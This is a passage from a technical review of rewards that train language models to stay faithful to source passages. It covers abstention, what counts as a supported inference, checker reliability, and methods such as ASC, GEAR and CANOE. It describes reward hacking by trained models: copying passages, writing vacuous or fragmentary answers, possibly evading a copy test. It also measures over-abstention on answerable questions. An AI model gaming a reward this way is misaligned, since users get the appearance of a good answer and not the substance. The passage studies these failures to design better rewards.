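The gains were smaller on Abstain-QA, which the model had not seen in training. Correct abstention rose from 30.0% to 40.1% and over-abstention from 15.3% to 16.8%. The 2,900 questions, by contrast, came mostly from the same collections as the supervised training examples. Prompting can also achieve much of the effect. Five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, raised the untrained model's correct abstention on the main test to 59.2%, with over-abstention at 23.2%.

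Thakur and colleagues found the same when they tested Abstain-R1 on their Minecraft questions with retrieved passages, which it had not been trained to use. It correctly abstained on 87.7% of unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of answerable ones. With the same prompt, the untrained model's rates were 75.7% and 75.9%. Training therefore raised correct abstention by 12 points and over-abstention by about three. They conclude that Abstain-R1 and the Trust-Align models moved along the existing trade-off without improving it. In their test, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched Abstain-R1's correct abstention rate while attempting more of the answerable questions.

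Abstain-R1's reward also has a drawback for questions about documents, because it encourages the model to guess when it recognizes that the passages contain the answer but can't work it out. In that case, a guess earns at least 0 and an abstention earns −1. A developer could avoid this by scoring wrong answers below abstentions on answerable questions too.

### Practice on hard but sufficient evidence

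Another remedy changes the training examples but not the reward. Park and colleagues create "hard positives" by taking passages that are sufficient to answer a question and mixing in irrelevant or weakly related ones. Because the answer is still there, the generator gets no reward for abstaining and has to learn to find the answer among the distractions.

Their argument for this uses a simple model in which each set of passages has a difficulty between 0 and 1, and the generator answers whenever the difficulty is below a cut-off. Suppose that all the sufficient passages in ordinary training have a difficulty of at most 0.6, while some insufficient passages are above that level. Raising the cut-off above 0.6 then gains no reward and loses some on the insufficient passages, so the best cut-off is 0.6 or lower. A generator trained this way will decline a question whose passages have a difficulty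 of 0.7, even if it could answer correctly. Adding enough sufficient examples above 0.6 raises the best cut-off, as long as the generator can answer some of them correctly. The proof doesn't include an estimate of how many examples a real training run needs.

Removing the hard positives made the generator decline more often during training on questions it should have answered. It also lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on seven question sets from 47.2% to 44.6%. This test didn't allow abstention, so refusals don't explain the lower accuracy. The drop suggests that a model that abstains too much in training learns less about how to answer.

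Hard positives therefore reduced over-abstention during training and improved answering. It is less clear whether they also preserve correct abstention, because the main scores don't measure it. In a separate test with abstention switched on, the system decided when to abstain more accurately than two rival search systems. But those systems had no option to abstain, and the researchers counted them as abstaining when they searched until the maximum number of turns.

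A short final training stage can help if the finished system should always answer. After the main training, Park and colleagues trained for about 100 more steps with a reward for correct answers only, which raised average accuracy by another 0.7 points. That reward has a threshold of 0, so it makes sense only if some other part of the system decides when to decline.

### The cost of knowing what is answerable

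Unlike a faithfulness reward, all of these remedies need an answer key or labels. The three-way reward needs reference answers. Abstain-R1 needs a label for each question and a reference explanation of what is missing. Park and colleagues decide whether passages are sufficient mainly by checking whether one of them contains the exact text of the reference answer. This check takes little compute, but it misses answers that are worded differently and accepts passages that only happen to mention the right name.

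A developer without reference answers could use a language model to judge whether the passages are sufficient, as Joren and colleagues did for evaluation. The reward could then be 0 for abstaining when the passages are sufficient, 1 for abstaining when they aren't, and the faithfulness score for any other response. No published experiment described here has tested this combination. The reward would also need to check that the response addresses the question, to rule out empty answers. If the judge wrongly marks passages as insufficient whenever they only imply the answer, the model being trained will learn to decline questions that require an inference.

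## Which unstated inferences count as supported

Before developers can reward inference, they have to decide which unstated claims count as supported. A judge that rejects everything a passage only implies will teach a model to avoid inferences, but one that accepts anything plausible will also accept invented claims. Annotators often disagree about whether a passage supports an unstated claim, and a judge may apply a different standard from the one its developers intended.

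### Six kinds of unstated claim

The footbridge passages can illustrate the choices. In them, the council closed the bridge on 3 March because two hangers had corroded, and on 10 March it ordered new ones that take ten weeks to make and two weeks to fit. Each claim in this table goes further beyond the passages than the one before it.

| Kind of claim | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Two of the bridge's steel hangers had corroded." | New wording |
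| Arithmetic on stated figures | "The new hangers take twelve weeks to make and fit." | A sum |
| Joining two passages | "The council ordered new hangers a week after it closed the bridge." | A link between two dates |
| Everyday background knowledge | "The bridge will be closed over Easter." | The dates on which Easter can fall |
| Likely but uncertain conclusion | "The bridge will reopen at the start of June." | An assumption that the work goes to plan |
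| True fact from outside | "The bridge opened in 1931." | A fact in neither passage (suppose it is true) |

The boundaries are less clear than the table suggests. The second passage doesn't specify which bridge the new hangers are for, so even "The council ordered replacements for the corroded hangers" relies on an assumption, though hardly any reader would notice it. Wording matters too. "If the work goes to plan, the bridge can reopen around 2 June" needs little more than arithmetic, because it states the assumption that the version in the table leaves unstated.

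### Entailment and the "according to" test

In the strict sense, a source entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the source is. Many entailment classifiers label a claim as entailed, contradicted or neutral. The neutral label covers both invented claims and true facts from elsewhere, since neither follows from the source.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, separate these cases. Let D be the document, E knowledge of the world, s the sentence under test and ⊨ "entails". Their main categories are:

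- **Explicitly supported:** D ⊨ s, and D contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in s.
- **Implicitly supported:** D ⊨ s, but D has no equivalent for some part of s.
- **Out-dependent:** D alone does not entail s, but D and E together do.
- **Fabricated:** D and E together do not entail s, and s does not contradict D.
- **Contradicting:** D ⊨ not s.

Knowing what words mean doesn't count as outside knowledge. One article in the collection reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus won his sixth green jacket in 1986. A summary that credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament is out-dependent, because the reader has to know that Masters champions receive a green jacket. Another article, on the athletics world championships, reports that both the 2021 and 2007 hosts won the event without a bidding process. The summary's remark that this was "not the first time" has implicit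 support, because it follows from the article even though the article doesn't state it.

By these definitions, the footbridge paraphrase is explicitly supported, and the sum and the joined dates are implicitly supported. Easter and the 1931 opening date are both out-dependent, although the passages contribute nothing to the 1931 date. A developer who wants to allow one and forbid the other therefore needs a further distinction. The June reopening date would count as fabricated, even though it is a sensible estimate.

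*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines support with a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A source P supports a statement s if a "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". Annotators first work out what the statement means in context. For example, if a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, the reply "25 years old" means "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released."

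AIS allows some reasoning. A passage that gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date supports a claim about his age at its release, even though the reader has to subtract. In a harder example, the passage gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. Besides adding the times, the reader must know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the claim refers to the cinema versions.

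In principle, AIS is looser than strict entailment, because a hearer uses background knowledge and can accept a claim without being certain of it. In practice, Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to assume nothing beyond the text and to reject a whole answer if any part of it failed. Under those instructions, the first three footbridge claims would pass and the 1931 date would fail. Whether the Easter and June claims passed would depend on the annotator and on the level of confidence chosen. Rashkin and colleagues let users of AIS decide how much synthesis they want from a model.

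### An ambassador and a copper tool

In Roit and colleagues' summarization experiment, one article named Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the model's summary called him the Irish ambassador. Roit and colleagues accept that this was true but argue that the model should not add such details. By Ding and colleagues' definitions, the added job title is out-dependent.

The reward didn't enforce that rule. Human raters judged 39 of 100 summaries from the most faithful model to be unsupported, and 28 of those contained a small addition, usually of this kind. The entailment classifier that supplied the reward accepted most of these 28. Roit and colleagues suggest that the classifier's own knowledge may have interfered with its judgments, in which case that knowledge partly determined what the model could add.

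The example also shows how a true addition can mislead. A Kevin O'Malley was the United States ambassador to Ireland from 2014 to 2017. If he is the man in the article, "Irish ambassador" is only loosely true. A reader could easily think that he represented Ireland, and nothing in the article would correct that impression.

The other case comes from the Minecraft test by Thakur and colleagues, in which models search a copy of the game's wiki from before copper tools were added. Some questions, such as whether copper tools accept an enchantment that iron tools accept, can be answered only by assuming that an old rule extends to a new item. Thakur and colleagues kept these questions and labelled them unanswerable, because nothing available to the model answers them.

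A model could know O'Malley's job but could only guess whether the enchantment works on copper tools, so a flat "yes" about the tools is harder to defend than supplying the ambassador's title. But a player might well prefer "Iron tools accept it, so copper ones may too, though the wiki doesn't cover them" to a refusal. This reply states a supported fact and marks the rest as a guess.

### How often models add things, and how often they are right

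*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) checked 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 summaries that the language model BART wrote of BBC articles. About two thirds followed from the article, 15.5% did not but were true, and 14.8% were neither supported nor true. In one summary, the article's "Mr Juncker" became "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which many readers would find helpful.

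An addition from outside the article was therefore about as likely to be false as true, and a reader with only the article could not tell which. The true share may be somewhat higher, because annotators marked an addition as false if they found nothing online to confirm or refute it. Current models also encode far more facts than BART. But Cao and colleagues found signs that BART had learned many of its true additions from the other BBC articles it was trained on, so fewer of its additions might have been true for an unfamiliar kind of source.

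Summaries of conversations can contain a different kind of addition, which *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) calls "circumstantial inference". The model draws a plausible conclusion from indirect evidence. In one dialogue, Greg calls Betsy "honey" and they argue about who will collect Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", though neither speaker says he is. Speakers leave out what they both know, so a summary written for an outsider may have to supply it.

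Ferracane and colleagues found that such inferences made up about 38% of the errors in summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, but only 1% of those in BART's. They argue that many of these inferences are reasonable in ordinary conversation. Some are less certain than "their son". In another dialogue, Cameron calls Peyton "honey" and the summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter, but people also call their partners "honey". Ferracane and colleagues also point out that inferring diabetes from a doctor and patient's talk about blood sugar has higher stakes than guessing a family relationship.

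More recent models also add information. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries by models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, and found 61% explicitly supported, 13% implicitly supported and 9% out-dependent. About 15% were fabricated or contradicted the document. For GPT-5, only 6% were fabricated or contradictory, but 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous. How borderline sentences are scored can therefore affect the faithfulness score of a model like GPT-5 more than clear errors do.

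### How far people agree

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives borderline cases their own labels. An addition is "benign" if the source doesn't support it but world knowledge, common sense or logic does, so that a reader would accept or welcome it. It is "questionable" if people might disagree about whether the source supports it. Clear errors are "unwanted". Automatic checkers had disagreed on most of the dataset's 660 summaries, which were written by ten models.

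The ranking of models depended on which additions counted as faults. GPT-4o had the fewest summaries with unwanted content (39.3%, against 44.3% for GPT-3.5-Turbo). When benign and questionable additions also counted, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the fewest faulty summaries (62.3%, against 65.6% for GPT-4o). Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fourth place to joint seventh because 21% of its summaries had benign additions but nothing worse.

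In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) asked annotators whether short answers were correct, without requiring a source to support every detail. The table compares agreement in four of these studies. Each measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

| Study | What annotators judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
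| Rashkin and colleagues | Whether the source supports everything in an output | 0.69 to 0.79 |
| Bao and colleagues | Consistent or unwanted, borderline cases left out | 0.75 |
| Bao and colleagues | The same, with benign counted as consistent | 0.68 |
| Bao and colleagues | The same, with questionable as a third category | 0.58 |
| Cao and colleagues | Whether a detail follows from the source and, if not, whether it is true | 0.81 |
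| Valjakka and colleagues | Whether a short answer is factually correct | 0.81 |

The three FaithBench rows are the most informative because they come from the same annotators and summaries. Agreement fell as more borderline cases were included, even though most of the annotators were experts and had already discussed their differences. Before that discussion, agreement was sometimes as low as 0. In the studies with the two highest figures, annotators could look things up to decide whether a claim was true. That may be easier than deciding whether a source supports the claim, but those annotators also judged shorter texts, which could explain the higher agreement.

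Annotators can disagree about very small inferences. In the AIS study, a user asked about awards won by Ann Veneman, and the document called her only "Veneman" and "she". Three of five annotators decided that the document did not support an answer giving her full name. When two of the researchers labelled a sample themselves, they tended to be stricter than the annotators.

Discussion doesn't always remove labelling mistakes. Ding and colleagues found a FaithBench summary claiming that the golfer Camilo Villegas tied a record by scoring two holes-in-one. The record was for five holes-in-one by all players in one day, so the claim was false, but one of four annotators had labelled it benign and two questionable. Annotators can therefore use a "benign" category to accept errors that merely sound reasonable.

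### What checkers accept

Ding and colleagues tested checkers against their own labels, leaving out borderline sentences. They report balanced accuracy, which averages a checker's success rates on faithful and unfaithful sentences. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-5 scored 82.5% and caught 71% of unfaithful sentences. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, the checker Pham and colleagues used for their reward, scored 60.8% and caught about 26%. The documents came from FaithBench, so they were harder than average.

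When language models could choose among all the categories, they mostly labelled out-dependent sentences as supported. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models didn't detect that they were using their own knowledge. This matches what happened with O'Malley's title. A developer who wants to forbid outside facts therefore can't assume that a checker will enforce the rule. Checkers also favour copied wording, which can bias them in the other direction, against sound inferences.

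GPT-5's most cautious label, "explicitly supported", was more dependable. With access to relevant web pages, GPT-5 gave over 60% of sentences this label, and fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful. A developer could accept these sentences automatically and have people review the rest.

Circumstantial inferences are also hard to detect. Four standard checkers did no better than guessing on the dialogue summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B. Ferracane and colleagues reached 70.3% balanced accuracy by prompting ChatGPT separately for each type of error. On FaithBench, the best checker in the original study scored 58%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) later reported 71.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model with a new prompting method.

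Instructions can greatly change the standard a checker applies. Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers to factual questions, each with a short reference answer. In one prompt, they told the checker to test whether the reference supported the answer. In another, they told it to look for contradictions and false details, and not to count something as an error just because it was missing from the reference. The percentages below, calculated from the published counts, compare the checker's verdicts with human labels of factual correctness.

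| Checker | Instruction | Correct answers flagged | Incorrect answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | None | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Test support | 76% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Test correctness | 15% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Test support | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Test correctness | 11% | 14% |

GPT-5.4 applied the first instruction literally, while Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have accepted true additions under either instruction. The same prompt can therefore make the reward strict with one checker and loose with another. When the researchers removed the additions from a sample of answers, the share of correct answers flagged under the first prompt fell from 53% to 23%, so true additions caused many of the disagreements.

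These figures overstate the difference for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A reference answer may be a few words long, so almost any full sentence adds something to it, while retrieved passages contain much more information. Valjakka and colleagues also stress that support from the source is often the right standard for RAG and summarization, so flagging a true addition is an error only if the developer wanted to allow such additions.

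### Does faithfulness training weaken reasoning?

A model trained on a strict reward could lose the ability to draw inferences, or keep the ability but stop using it. To tell which happened, a study would have to test the same model before and after training, using questions that require several facts, questions that require the model's own knowledge, and passages containing errors. It would also have to make the model attempt every question. None of the experiments described so far does all of this for a faithfulness reward, so the evidence is indirect.

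Many studies measure only whether faithfulness improved, which doesn't show whether reasoning got better, got worse or stayed the same. For example, *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains on 11 tasks from reinforcement learning on synthetic questions with short, checkable answers.

In the CopyPasteLLM experiments, training barely changed accuracy on the biomedical questions that experts had initially disagreed on. This suggests that it did little damage to reasoning from implicit evidence, although expert disagreement only roughly indicates how much inference a question needs. As intended, the trained models were also more likely to follow passages that contradict common knowledge, but this makes them more vulnerable to false sources.

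The Trust-Align models seemed slightly less accurate even on the Minecraft questions they still attempted, which could reflect weaker reasoning, less use of memory or both. The experiment with an all-or-nothing factuality reward more clearly separated the ability to answer from the willingness to answer, because the trained model was as accurate as before when told to guess. But that reward penalized contradictions and not missing support, so a stricter reward might have a different effect.

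Cao and colleagues compared how much outside knowledge a summarizer used before and after training that penalized details a classifier labelled false. The training did not penalize true details that were missing from the article.

| Training | Details judged true | Details not found in the article | True details from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8% | 42.0% | 21.4% |
| Penalty of 2 for false details | 90.1% | 37.2% | 24.0% |
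| Penalty of 4 for false details | 92.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% |

False details became rarer without any loss of true background facts. The classifier that guided the training also produced the first and last columns, so those gains may be partly an artefact. But the middle column comes from a simple comparison with the article, and its fall suggests that the model stopped adding some things. The experiment shows that training can reduce inventions without suppressing outside knowledge if the reward distinguishes between the two. We can't tell from it how a strict reward would have affected the same model.

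### Choosing between strict and loose support

The main argument for strict support is that many readers can't check what a model adds. If someone asks what a contract requires, a true statement about contracts in general can look like a term of that contract. A citation makes this worse, because the reader will assume that the cited page contains the claim. About half of BART's additions were false, and even if a model were much more accurate, readers still couldn't tell which additions to trust. Strict support also lets a developer settle disputes by pointing to the text.

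People who summarize documents often add context. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators found that articles fully supported only 54% of the human-written news summaries they could understand. One summary said that the football club Blackpool was bottom of its league, which the article didn't mention but readers probably knew. Maynez and colleagues also argue for summaries that reflect their audience and subject. A reader new to European politics learns more from "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" than from "Mr Juncker". The 54% figure doesn't prove that readers want such additions, though, because the journalists weren't trying to write summaries that the article alone would support.

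These arguments conflict much less over some of the six kinds of claim than over others. Paraphrase, arithmetic and joined passages use only what the source contains, so a reader with the passages can verify them. Rejecting them makes answers less useful without protecting anyone, so even a strict reward should accept them. Outside facts can't be verified from the passages. A tool for contracts or medical records should leave them out, while a news assistant could include them in separate sentences that don't cite the article.

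Labellers need more specific rules for background knowledge and uncertain conclusions. A developer can list the knowledge they may assume, such as calendar dates, units and well-known abbreviations, and tell them to accept a likely conclusion only if the answer states what it depends on. The June reopening date would then pass only with the condition "if the work goes to plan". In a medical summary, "the patient discussed blood sugar" would pass, but "the patient has diabetes" would need a diagnosis in the record.

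Labellers will still disagree about some cases, so a single vote isn't enough. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a practical method: two people label each sentence, and the researchers add more labellers, up to six, only if the first two disagree. Sentences that labellers still disagree about make poor training data for a checker, but they show the developer where the written rule needs another example.

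## Rewards that pay for synthesis and inference

A better reward would credit what a model works out or puts in its own words, but not copying or saying nothing. One approach keeps the checker but gives no credit for copied or empty sentences. Another trains the model on questions with known answers, so it earns credit for a correct conclusion even if no passage states it.

### Authored-Sentence Credit

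Pham and colleagues designed Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC) to block the shortcuts they had found. It changes how GRPO scores an answer and what it compares the score with. Each sentence gets its own credit:

credit = copy test × vacuity test × support score

- The copy test gives 0 if the sentence counts as copied under the five-word rule, and 1 otherwise.
- The vacuity test gives 0 if the checker accepts the sentence from the question alone, and 1 otherwise.
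- The support score depends on p, the checker's probability that the passages support the sentence. It is 0 if p is at most 0.5 and 1 + log₂ p above that.

The support score is therefore 0.26 when p is 0.6, 0.68 when p is 0.8 and 0.93 when p is 0.95. Because the credit is a product, a sentence that fails any test gets no credit, so copied and invented sentences both get none.

GRPO compares whole answers, but ASC compares sentences. It pools all the sentences from all the answers to a question, then calculates

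advantage = (credit − average credit) ÷ standard deviation of the credits

Every word takes the advantage of its own sentence. ASC needs no reference answers and no model besides the checker.

### Two answers scored by hand

Suppose a model writes two answers to the footbridge question, the second of which is answer A from the first section, with its invented road bridge. The checker's probabilities in this example are made up.

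| Sentence | p | Credit | GRPO advantage | ASC advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer 1** | | | | |
| "An inspection had found corrosion in two of its steel hangers." (copied) | 0.99 | 0 | +1 | −1.00 |
| "The Mill Lane footbridge is closed." (vacuous) | 0.97 | 0 | +1 | −1.00 |
| "The new parts will take twelve weeks to make and fit." | 0.90 | 0.85 | +1 | +1.19 |
| **Answer 2** | | | | |
| "The bridge is closed because two of its steel hangers have corroded." | 0.95 | 0.93 | −1 | +1.39 |
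| "The council ordered replacements on 10 March, and making and fitting them takes twelve weeks." | 0.80 | 0.68 | −1 | +0.75 |
| "It should therefore reopen around the start of June." | 0.60 | 0.26 | −1 | −0.32 |
| "Until then, walkers can use the road bridge nearby." | 0.05 | 0 | −1 | −1.00 |

The ordinary faithfulness reward R is 1 for the first answer and 0.75 for the second. GRPO therefore reinforces the copied and vacuous sentences and makes everything in the second answer less likely, including its two good explanations. Under ASC, the mean and standard deviation of the seven credits are both 0.39. The copied, vacuous and invented sentences all get an advantage of −1, and the well-supported authored ones get positive advantages whichever answer they are in.

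Deleting the sentence about the road bridge would raise the second answer's R to 1, but under ASC it would slightly lower the other sentences' advantages by raising the average credit.

The sentence with the June date still earns below-average credit because the checker's confidence in it is only 60%, even though no other sentence gives the user a reopening date for the bridge. Its credit would reach the average at a confidence of about 66%. If every accepted sentence earned a full point regardless of confidence, the date's advantage would be about +0.87. Grading credit by confidence therefore favours safe restatements over plausible inferences in which the checker has less confidence.

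Pham and colleagues prove that a sentence that fails a test always gets the lowest advantage in its group, and that this advantage is negative if any sentence in the group earns credit. The proof covers an abstention only if it fails a test. An abstention such as "The passages give no reopening date" can earn credit if the checker finds that the passages support it and the question alone does not.

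### What ASC achieved

Pham and colleagues trained four models on 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. They tested them on new questions from both collections and on three others, ClapNQ, ELI5 and ExpertQA, which they had kept out of training. A different model, Gemma-4-31B, judged whether the passages supported each authored sentence. These are averages over the five collections, before and after training:

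| Model | Unsupported authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% → 2.9% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 28% → 22% | 4.9% → 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% → 5.4% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 30% → 24% | 5.3% → 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% → 10.9% | 1.1 → 1.6 | 38% → 25% | 4.7% → 0.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% → 16.1% | 0.9 → 1.6 | 40% → 25% | 4.3% → 2.5% |

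ASC reduced the error rate of authored sentences in all 20 combinations of model and collection, by a median of 38%, and the reduction was statistically significant in 14. It also raised the number of supported authored sentences per answer by a median of 46%. It did not increase copying, vacuous sentences or abstentions by more than three points, or shorten answers by more than 15%, in any combination. Three other rewards cut the error rate by 31% to 36%, but had at least one of these side effects in 55 of 60 results.

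Two human annotators also found an improvement, but a smaller one than Gemma did. Without knowing which model had written each answer, they judged one authored sentence from each of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 250 ELI5 questions. They found 33.2% of these sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after, a relative drop of 25%. When Gemma judged all the authored sentences for the same model and collection, the unsupported share fell from 27.9% to 17.4%, a relative drop of 38%.

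ASC didn't clearly improve whole answers. Two language models compared ASC's answers with the untrained models' and preferred ASC's 51.0% and 49.1% of the time, counting ties as half. Human annotators preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model's in 12, a difference that could be due to chance. ASC is still an advance because it reduced errors and copying while holding quality steady, whereas the other rewards mostly made answers worse.

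### Which parts matter

Training Qwen3.5-9B with one part of ASC removed at a time shows what each part contributes. The error rates below are averages of the published figures for the five collections.

| Version | Unsupported authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% | 27.9% |
| Full ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 13.3% |
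| No copy test | 2.5% | 2.6 | 33.3% | 11.2% |
| No vacuity test | 4.0% | 2.9 | 21.3% | 19.1% |
| Full point for any accepted sentence | 3.5% | 3.0 | 20.9% | 12.8% |
| One advantage for the whole answer | 4.0% | 3.3 | 25.1% | 18.3% |

Without the copy test, the model copied more than before training. The sentences it wrote itself had the lowest error rate in the table, but it wrote fewer of them. Without the vacuity test, the error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

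The last row tests one of ASC's two changes to GRPO, the new credit, while keeping one advantage for the whole answer. This already produced more authored content and less copying than the untrained model. But errors fell less than half as much as with full ASC, so most of the full reduction depended on comparing sentences with each other. Grading the credit also reduced errors. A developer who wants more inference could try the ungraded version, which would not penalize sentences for the checker's uncertainty but would have a somewhat higher error rate. Pham and colleagues did not measure inference under either version.

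### What ASC leaves open

The copy test only matches strings, so a model could learn to evade it by changing a word in every run of five. Pham and colleagues looked for this and did not find it. Only 9.2% of the trained models' authored sentences had a copy share just below the threshold, compared with 11.3% before training. Close paraphrases also became rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations. ASC made models copy less, but the typical authored sentence stayed as close to its nearest source sentence as before, with a median similarity of 0.42 on a measure of shared word order. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might still learn to evade the test.

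It is also unclear whether ASC encourages inference. An inference earns credit only if the checker accepts it, and the models in these experiments were prompted to use only information stated in the passages. The results therefore show that the models restate the passages more reliably, and may show some synthesis, but they don't show that the models draw more inferences.

ASC also makes models too willing to answer. Gemma judged that the passages lacked the answer in 85% of the cases where an untrained model abstained, but the trained models answered most of those questions anyway. In 181 such cases, ASC's answer won 32% of comparisons against the abstention, even though only 5.5% of its authored sentences were unsupported. A model can evidently write true sentences about the passages without answering the question. Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with a reward for justified abstention,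 but they haven't tested this. They also didn't train any model larger than 9 billion parameters.

### Copying in reasoning traces

Many current models write a long reasoning trace before they answer, and they can copy heavily in that trace even if the final answer is original. Fang and colleagues measured this copying in seven models with GSM-Infinite, a set of arithmetic problems whose figures are scattered through a long text. Each problem takes 10 to 20 operations, so no sentence in the text contains the answer.

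All seven models copied more as the text grew. With 8,000 tokens of text, between 20.0% (Claude Opus 4.5) and 43.7% (Qwen3.5-9B) of the three-word windows in their traces matched the source. With 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 29.7% and Qwen-3.5-Plus 70.8%. More than half of Qwen3.5-9B's ten-word windows also matched, so it was copying long stretches of the source.

Heavy copying was correlated with wrong answers. When fewer than 40% of DeepSeek-V3.2's ten-word windows matched the source, it solved 55% to 64% of the problems in about 21,000 tokens. Above 40%, its accuracy dropped to 11% and then to zero, while its traces grew to more than 58,000 tokens. Copying may be a result of failure rather than its cause, since a model may copy when it is already unable to solve the problem. But the pattern remained when Fang and colleagues compared problems with similar numbers of steps. Copying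 could also plausibly cause failure by using up the available tokens, and several smaller models often reached their token limit before answering.

What the model copied mattered too. Traces that led to correct answers contained more of the relevant evidence and less of the rest. Fang and colleagues turned this difference into a reward called GEAR (Grounding Evidence-Aware Reward):

reward = accuracy + 0.1 × overlap with key evidence − 0.3 × overlap with distractors

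Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Each overlap is the share of the trace's three-word windows that match that part of the source. A correct answer therefore scores at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.1, so a wrong answer cannot outscore a correct one by quoting more. The overlap terms decide the ranking when the sampled answers are all correct or all wrong.

The method requires knowing which parts of the source are relevant. For puzzles, the program that generates them records this. For ordinary documents, Fang and colleagues first chose one to three short passages, then had a language model write a question that those passages could answer. They kept the question only if a second attempt to answer it from those passages alone gave the same answer.

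They trained three Qwen3.5 models with a relative of GRPO. These are average scores on five tests with up to 128,000 tokens of text:

| Reward | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 59.2 | 65.6 | 71.5 |
| Accuracy only | 70.2 | 73.4 | 75.3 |
| Accuracy and key evidence | 61.9 | 71.2 | 72.9 |
| Full GEAR | 74.8 | 76.2 | 77.4 |

GEAR beat the accuracy reward by 2.1 to 4.6 points. Rewarding overlap with the evidence without penalizing other copying made every model perform worse than it did with the accuracy reward alone, because a model that copies everything also copies the evidence. Using only the penalty was also harmful. On shorter texts, it lowered Qwen3.5-9B's average from 78.5 to 72.0, perhaps because it discouraged the model from quoting anything.

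With the full reward, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's overlap on Ruler, a test of finding items in long texts, fell from 35.7% to 27.0%. Its traces also became about a quarter shorter.

GEAR rewards selective copying rather than paraphrase. A trace that restates the evidence in new words earns nothing from the middle term, while one that quotes the same evidence repeatedly can earn more. This is acceptable in working notes, where exact figures matter, but the term would be a poor choice for the answer a user reads. Only the accuracy term can reward inference, and it requires a reference answer.

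### Correct answers to questions about a passage

CANOE, a method from Si and colleagues, uses reference answers instead of a faithfulness checker. The researchers took about 30,000 facts from Wikidata, an open database. Each fact consists of two things and the relation between them. GPT-4o then wrote passages and questions based on these facts. The facts supply the answers, so a program can check the model's replies.

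Some of the 10,000 training questions require joining two to four facts. For example, a question might ask where a book's author was born, when the passage names the author in one place and gives the author's birthplace in another. Other questions add passages that are irrelevant or contradict common knowledge.

The model writes its reasoning, then a full answer in sentences, then a short answer of a few words. It earns a point for each of three things:

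- The short answer exactly matches the reference.
- The model can still produce the correct short answer after reading its own full answer in place of the passage.
- The output has the required format.

The second point substitutes for checking the full answer directly. In early experiments without it, the models learned to reply with fragments of the passage. Asked to summarize an article about the business of comedy, one model wrote only "Comedy clubs." GPT-4o rated this model's long answers 23.5% on average, compared with 64.3% before training and 79.7% with the full method. A reward for correct short answers can therefore teach copying, as a faithfulness reward can.

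CANOE rewards conclusions that no single statement in a passage contains. CANOE training raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on ConFiQA's multi-step questions from 55.9% to 80.1%. ConFiQA's passages contradict common knowledge, so part of the gain may come from relying more on the passage rather than from better reasoning. In a cleaner comparison, Si and colleagues replaced the multi-step training questions with simple ones. Accuracy on short-answer tasks fell from 73.1% to 69.4%, so training on questions that require combining facts helped.

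One example shows both the benefit and the risk. A user asks what Greeks say when they break plates, and the passages mention only a television episode in which a character breaks plates and shouts "Opa!" The untrained model replied that the passages didn't give the answer. The CANOE model described the episode and inferred that "Opa!" might be a common phrase on such occasions, which is sensible and suitably hedged. It then added that the word often expresses joy or approval, which is true but seems to come from outside the passages.

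The reward would not discourage that addition, because a full answer earns the point if it leads to the correct short answer, whatever else it contains. A model could also earn the point by copying the whole passage. Every training question has an answer, so abstaining never earns the accuracy point. CANOE is therefore better for training models to use passages than for preventing unsupported detail.

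### Judging each step of the reasoning

A correct final answer can follow from false reasoning. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) proposed a reward that also scores each sentence of the reasoning against evidence from Wikipedia. A sentence scores +1 if the evidence entails it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. The total reward is 1 for a correct answer, plus the average of these scores.

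The method also changes the advantage of individual sentences. The two right-hand columns show the result when an output's own advantage is +1 or −1:

| Evidence and sentence | Output advantage +1 | Output advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|
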